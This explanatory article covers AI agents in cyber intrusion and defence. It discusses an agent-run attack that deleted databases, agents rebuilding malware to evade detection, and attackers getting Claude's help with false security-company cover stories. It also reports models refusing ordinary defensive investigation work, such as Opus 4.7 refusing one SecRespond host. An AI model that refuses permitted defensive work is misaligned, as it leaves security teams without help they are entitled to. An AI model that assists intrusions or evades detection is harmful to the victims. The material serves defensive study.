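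The attack was careless. The program displayed the encryption key once and never saved it, so the victim could not have recovered the records by paying. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a standard example from Bitcoin's technical documentation. The model may have reproduced it from its training data, in which case any payment would have gone to a stranger. But the address works, and Clark can't rule out that the operator controls it.

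### Comments as indicators

Clark suggests that defenders use such comments to detect and triage attacks. In the haulage firm's case, an analyst who finds a script on FIN-07 has to work out its purpose from the code. If the script had a comment about which databases to delete first, the analyst would understand its purpose in seconds.

But a comment is only a lead. Legitimate developers also use language models to write code, so explanatory comments may suggest that a model wrote a script without suggesting that an intruder ran it. Comments can also be wrong. A comment in one of JadePuffer's programs described the databases it was about to delete as "already backed up" to another server, but Clark found no evidence of any backup. A company that relied on the comment might tell its customers that a thief had their data when the data no longer existed. An intruder could also write false comments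 on purpose.

Comments are unlikely to last as an indicator, because an operator can easily tell the agent not to write them or use ordinary software to strip them out before each program runs. This makes them as fragile as file hashes. Searching for exact wording is even less reliable, because a model may phrase the same comment differently next time. Defenders can also read comments only if they keep the code that ran. A process log that records only the program's name would have missed all of JadePuffer's comments.

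Other traces may also become less useful. Analysts often link attacks by details that criminals reuse, such as an email address or the name of the table that holds the ransom note. Clark found no earlier record of JadePuffer's email address, and the table's name matched no known campaign. If a model invents new details for each victim, analysts can use them to identify that attack but not to link it to others.

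Malware signatures have a similar problem. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents monitored whether security products had detected its malware. When one had, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected again. Anthropic says attackers could now, at least in theory, evade new detections faster than defenders can produce them.

Behaviour is harder to disguise. JadePuffer set up a scheduled task that contacted an outside server every 30 minutes, and rewriting the task's code would not hide the repeated connections from the network log. Speed is another clue, since few people can diagnose a failed login and write a fix in half a minute. An operator can slow the agent down, but then loses some of the benefit of using one. Legitimate automation is also fast, so speed alone doesn't identify an intruder, and it will become less distinctive as companies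 run more agents.

An intruding agent also has to read its surroundings, so defenders can plant text for it, just as intruders can plant evidence to mislead an investigating agent. During the JadePuffer attack, the agent read planted text and took an action that made sense only if it had understood the text. It did so again in sessions weeks apart. Planted text may remain useful for longer than the comments, because an operator can't stop an agent from reading unfamiliar text without making it worse at finding data.

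Finally, the company that runs the model also has records, and Anthropic discovered its cases through them. Victims normally can't see these records, and there may be none if the intruder runs an open model on private hardware. Anthropic reports that several intruders stole their victims' keys for AI services and used them to continue their attacks, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. One stolen key was in use for about three weeks. A company's own AI usage records are therefore worth checking after a break-in.

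### Who gains more?

Defenders start with some advantages. They own the logs, can search them legally and at leisure, and can prepare before an incident. A firm can write down what each table contains, and such notes helped GPT-5-mini on ExCyTIn-Bench. Defenders can also have agents look for weaknesses before an intruder does. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, spent two weeks using several leading models to search a test version of its own cloud platform for unsafe settings, and it found and fixed several real problems.

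Skilled analysts are also scarce, so a firm without any could gain a lot from even a mediocre agent. Anthropic used Claude extensively to analyse the data from its investigation of the espionage campaign, and argues that the abilities that make models useful to attackers also make them crucial for defence. Anthropic develops such models, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its basic point about shared skills is sound.

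The opposing argument is that intruders gain more from being able to understand an unfamiliar system, because defenders should already know their own. An intruder can also try many targets. If an agent has a 5% chance of breaking into any one company and tries 30, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or about 79%.

Once the intruder is inside, the same arithmetic favours the defenders. If an attack takes ten steps and the defenders have a 20% chance of noticing each one, the chance that they miss all ten is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%. Both calculations assume that the chances are independent. In the second, this assumption overstates the defenders' chance of noticing the attack, because a company that fails to log one step will often fail to log the others. Even after noticing the attack, the defenders have to find every persistence mechanism to remove the intruder,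 and the tests suggest that agents often miss some.

An agent's mistakes also tend to do less harm to an intruder than to an investigator. An intruder whose agent invents a password finds out as soon as the login fails, but there may be no such test for a finding invented by an investigator's agent. Somebody may then isolate a healthy computer or accuse an innocent employee. However, an intruder's failed attempts do leave records, which give a security team that reads them more chances to notice the attack.

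Published tests might also help intruders. Anyone can read that most models overlooked a particular change to a login script on one SecRespond host. Defenders can use the same result to add that script to a checklist the same day. The information is more dangerous where a company relies on an agent whose instructions nobody updates.

Whether defenders or intruders gain more overall is unclear and probably depends on the company. A company that keeps good logs, fixes flaws promptly and has staff who read the agent's reports can use most of the defenders' advantages. A company with old software and few logs gets little from an investigating agent, and Clark expects attacks on such neglected systems to increase because agents can try old, well-known flaws with very little effort.

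### The same models on both jobs

Kassianik and colleagues compared attack and defence more directly by giving the same models both kinds of task. The defensive task was Boss of the SOC, with its 31 questions about recorded attacks. The offensive task was Cybench, a set of 39 hacking-competition challenges in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. Each model attempted every question and challenge three times, for 93 defensive and 117 offensive runs, normally with a spending limit of $2.10 per run. Both kinds of agent used the same ReAct-style loop, with different tools.

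| Model | Offensive challenges solved | Offensive runs refused | Defensive points earned | Defensive runs with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 7 | 81.0% | 0 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4% | 0 | 73.0% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 10 | 83.7% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 5 | 93.9% | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 39 | 92.1% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 106 | 91.4% | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 117 | 88.4% | 5 |

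The two percentages are on different scales, so the table can't show whether a model is better at one job than the other. Opus 4.8 and Sol also appear to have memorised some of the answers, which would inflate their defensive scores.

The low offensive scores are mostly due to refusals. Sol refused 106 of its 117 runs and succeeded in the other 11. GPT-5.5's seven failures were all refusals, as were all but one of Terra's. These models may have accepted only the runs that looked least suspicious, but they clearly had far more offensive ability than their scores reflect. Fable 5 refused every run before using any tools, so its ability on this test is unknown.

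Kassianik and colleagues also measured how much a larger budget improves scores. They used completed runs to calculate what each model would have scored if stopped at $0.80. On the offensive challenges, the full budget raised Opus 4.8's score by 18.8 percentage points and DeepSeek v4 Flash's by 10.3. On the defensive questions, it added 2.6 points for Opus 4.8 and nothing for DeepSeek v4 Flash. They conclude that extra spending helps attackers more than investigators, who depend more on choosing the right searches.

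If this holds generally, it puts defenders at a disadvantage, because intruders could get better results by spending more but companies could not. But GPT-5.5 gained more on defence (6.9 points) than on offence (2.6 points). Part of the difference between the models comes from how much room each had to improve. With $0.80, Opus 4.8 already had 91.3% of the defensive points but had solved only 55.6% of the offensive challenges, while GPT-5.5 had solved 91.5% of the offensive challenges and had more room to improve on defence.

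Whether the offensive or defensive job was cheaper depended on the model. Based on the published totals, Opus 4.8 cost about $0.81 per offensive run and $0.31 per defensive run, while GPT-5.5 cost $0.36 and $0.61. These figures exclude the log system and the time an analyst spends checking the answer, both of which a real security team would have to pay for.

### A network with nobody watching

Competition challenges are small and self-contained. AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) used a simulated business network called Zero Energy, which is closer to a real company. Its designers had reviewed the network's security and planted no attack route. According to AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models broke through its security without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

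Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. This result would be unlikely if the model's true success rate on this network were below about 78%. However, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the public could not expect the same results from the ordinary version.

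More importantly for the comparison with defence, no security team was watching. The result shows that the model could get through the network's protections, but not that it could do so unnoticed. Five hours may be long enough for a team to respond if the attack triggers an alert and a person or agent investigates it properly. Giving an investigating agent the logs of these runs would be a good way to test this.

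GPT-6 Astra beat Zero Energy in every completed run, but on APTInvestBench its reports cited enough evidence for less than half of the attacker's actions. Much of this gap comes from the scoring, because the attacking agent needed only one route, while the investigator had to establish every action to get full marks. An investigator that established half of the actions would often have found enough to know that the company had an intruder.

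Still, offensive ability is improving fast. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that average success on CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage attacks, rose from 27% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% with GPT-6 Astra. On hard challenges involving real software and hardware, it rose from 17% to 39%, though neither model solved any in the most difficult category. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

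### When a model refuses to investigate

Developers train models to refuse to help with attacks, and they also run separate software that blocks dangerous requests. Investigators can set off the same safeguards, probably because their evidence is full of malware, stolen passwords and attackers' commands, and because a model has to describe an attack to explain how an intruder got in.

The clearest example of a model refusing defensive work is in SecRespond, where Claude Opus 4.7 refused every attempt at one of the ten hosts. Wang and colleagues averaged its scores over the other nine, which is reasonable for measuring ability, but for a security team a refusal is a failed investigation. Counting the refused host as zero would lower Opus 4.7's detection score from 79.0% to 71.1% and move it from first place to behind several other models. GPT-5 also returned policy errors during SIABench,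 another purely defensive test.

Refusals were rarer in the study by Kassianik and colleagues. They affected 5 of Fable 5's 93 defensive runs, 2 of Opus 4.8's and none of the GPT models'. Their effect on scores was smaller still, because an agent could refuse and then earn the points on a later attempt. But Boss of the SOC mainly involves searching logs, while SecRespond gives the agent the attacker's files and requires repair commands. SecRespond's tasks may therefore look much more like an attack.

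Refusals are also unpredictable, which may matter more to a security team than the average refusal rate. A tool that handles nine machines well and then stops at the tenth, in the middle of an incident, is harder to plan around than one that never handles malware.

Developers usually report the other side of this trade-off. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of whether the model could be tricked into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the terms used for alerts, this figure is the safeguard's recall. It does not measure the false positive rate, which would be the share of genuine investigators the safeguard turns away.

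### Checking who is asking

A model can't reliably tell a defender from an intruder by what they say. The operators of the espionage campaign told Claude they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences, and Anthropic describes this claim as the key to getting Claude's help. The extortionist in the August 2025 case used a similar cover story.

Developers have therefore begun to vet accounts instead of relying on the reasons users give for their requests. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic now routes riskier dual-use work through its Cyber Verification Program, which lets approved defenders keep using the models. OpenAI has a tiered scheme whose highest level includes a special cyber version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI has also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests that might be legitimate when they come from users the company has flagged as potentially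 high risk.

Kassianik and colleagues came closest to measuring whether verification helps defenders in practice. They ran the three GPT-5.6 models before and after their account passed the first level of OpenAI's checks.

| Model | Offence, before | Offence, after | Defence, before | Defence, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 85.5% | 92.1% | 77.9% |
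| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 72.6% | 83.7% | 71.2% |

Sol's jump on the offensive challenges is what one would expect if verification had lifted most of its refusals. Fewer refusals could help a company that wants to attack its own network to find the weak points. The models had refused none of the defensive questions before verification, yet all three defensive scores fell by 12 to 14 points. Passing an identity check seems unlikely to make a model worse at searching logs, so something else had probably changed between the runs. Kassianik and colleagues avoid attributing the differences to verification alone, and the unexplained drop in the defensive scores justifies the same caution about Sol's gain.

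A fairer test would compare verified and unverified accounts on the same days, using evidence known to cause refusals, such as the tenth SecRespond host.

Verification also gives intruders a new target. Anthropic reports that some groups have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. An intruder who steals a verified company's key might get the company's permissions, at least until someone notices the theft.

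The Chinese developer Moonshot removed attack material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. Unlike an account check, this would still have an effect when people run the model on their own computers. But investigators also need to know what attacks look like, and a model that has seen fewer of them may be worse at recognising one. Giving the same investigations to versions trained with and without the material would show how much of that ability is lost.

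For a small company, the difficulty with verification may be timing. The haulage firm has no security researchers and no reason to apply for special access before an incident. If it applies only after the alert on Tuesday morning, it may have to start the investigation with a model that refuses to analyze the script on FIN-07.
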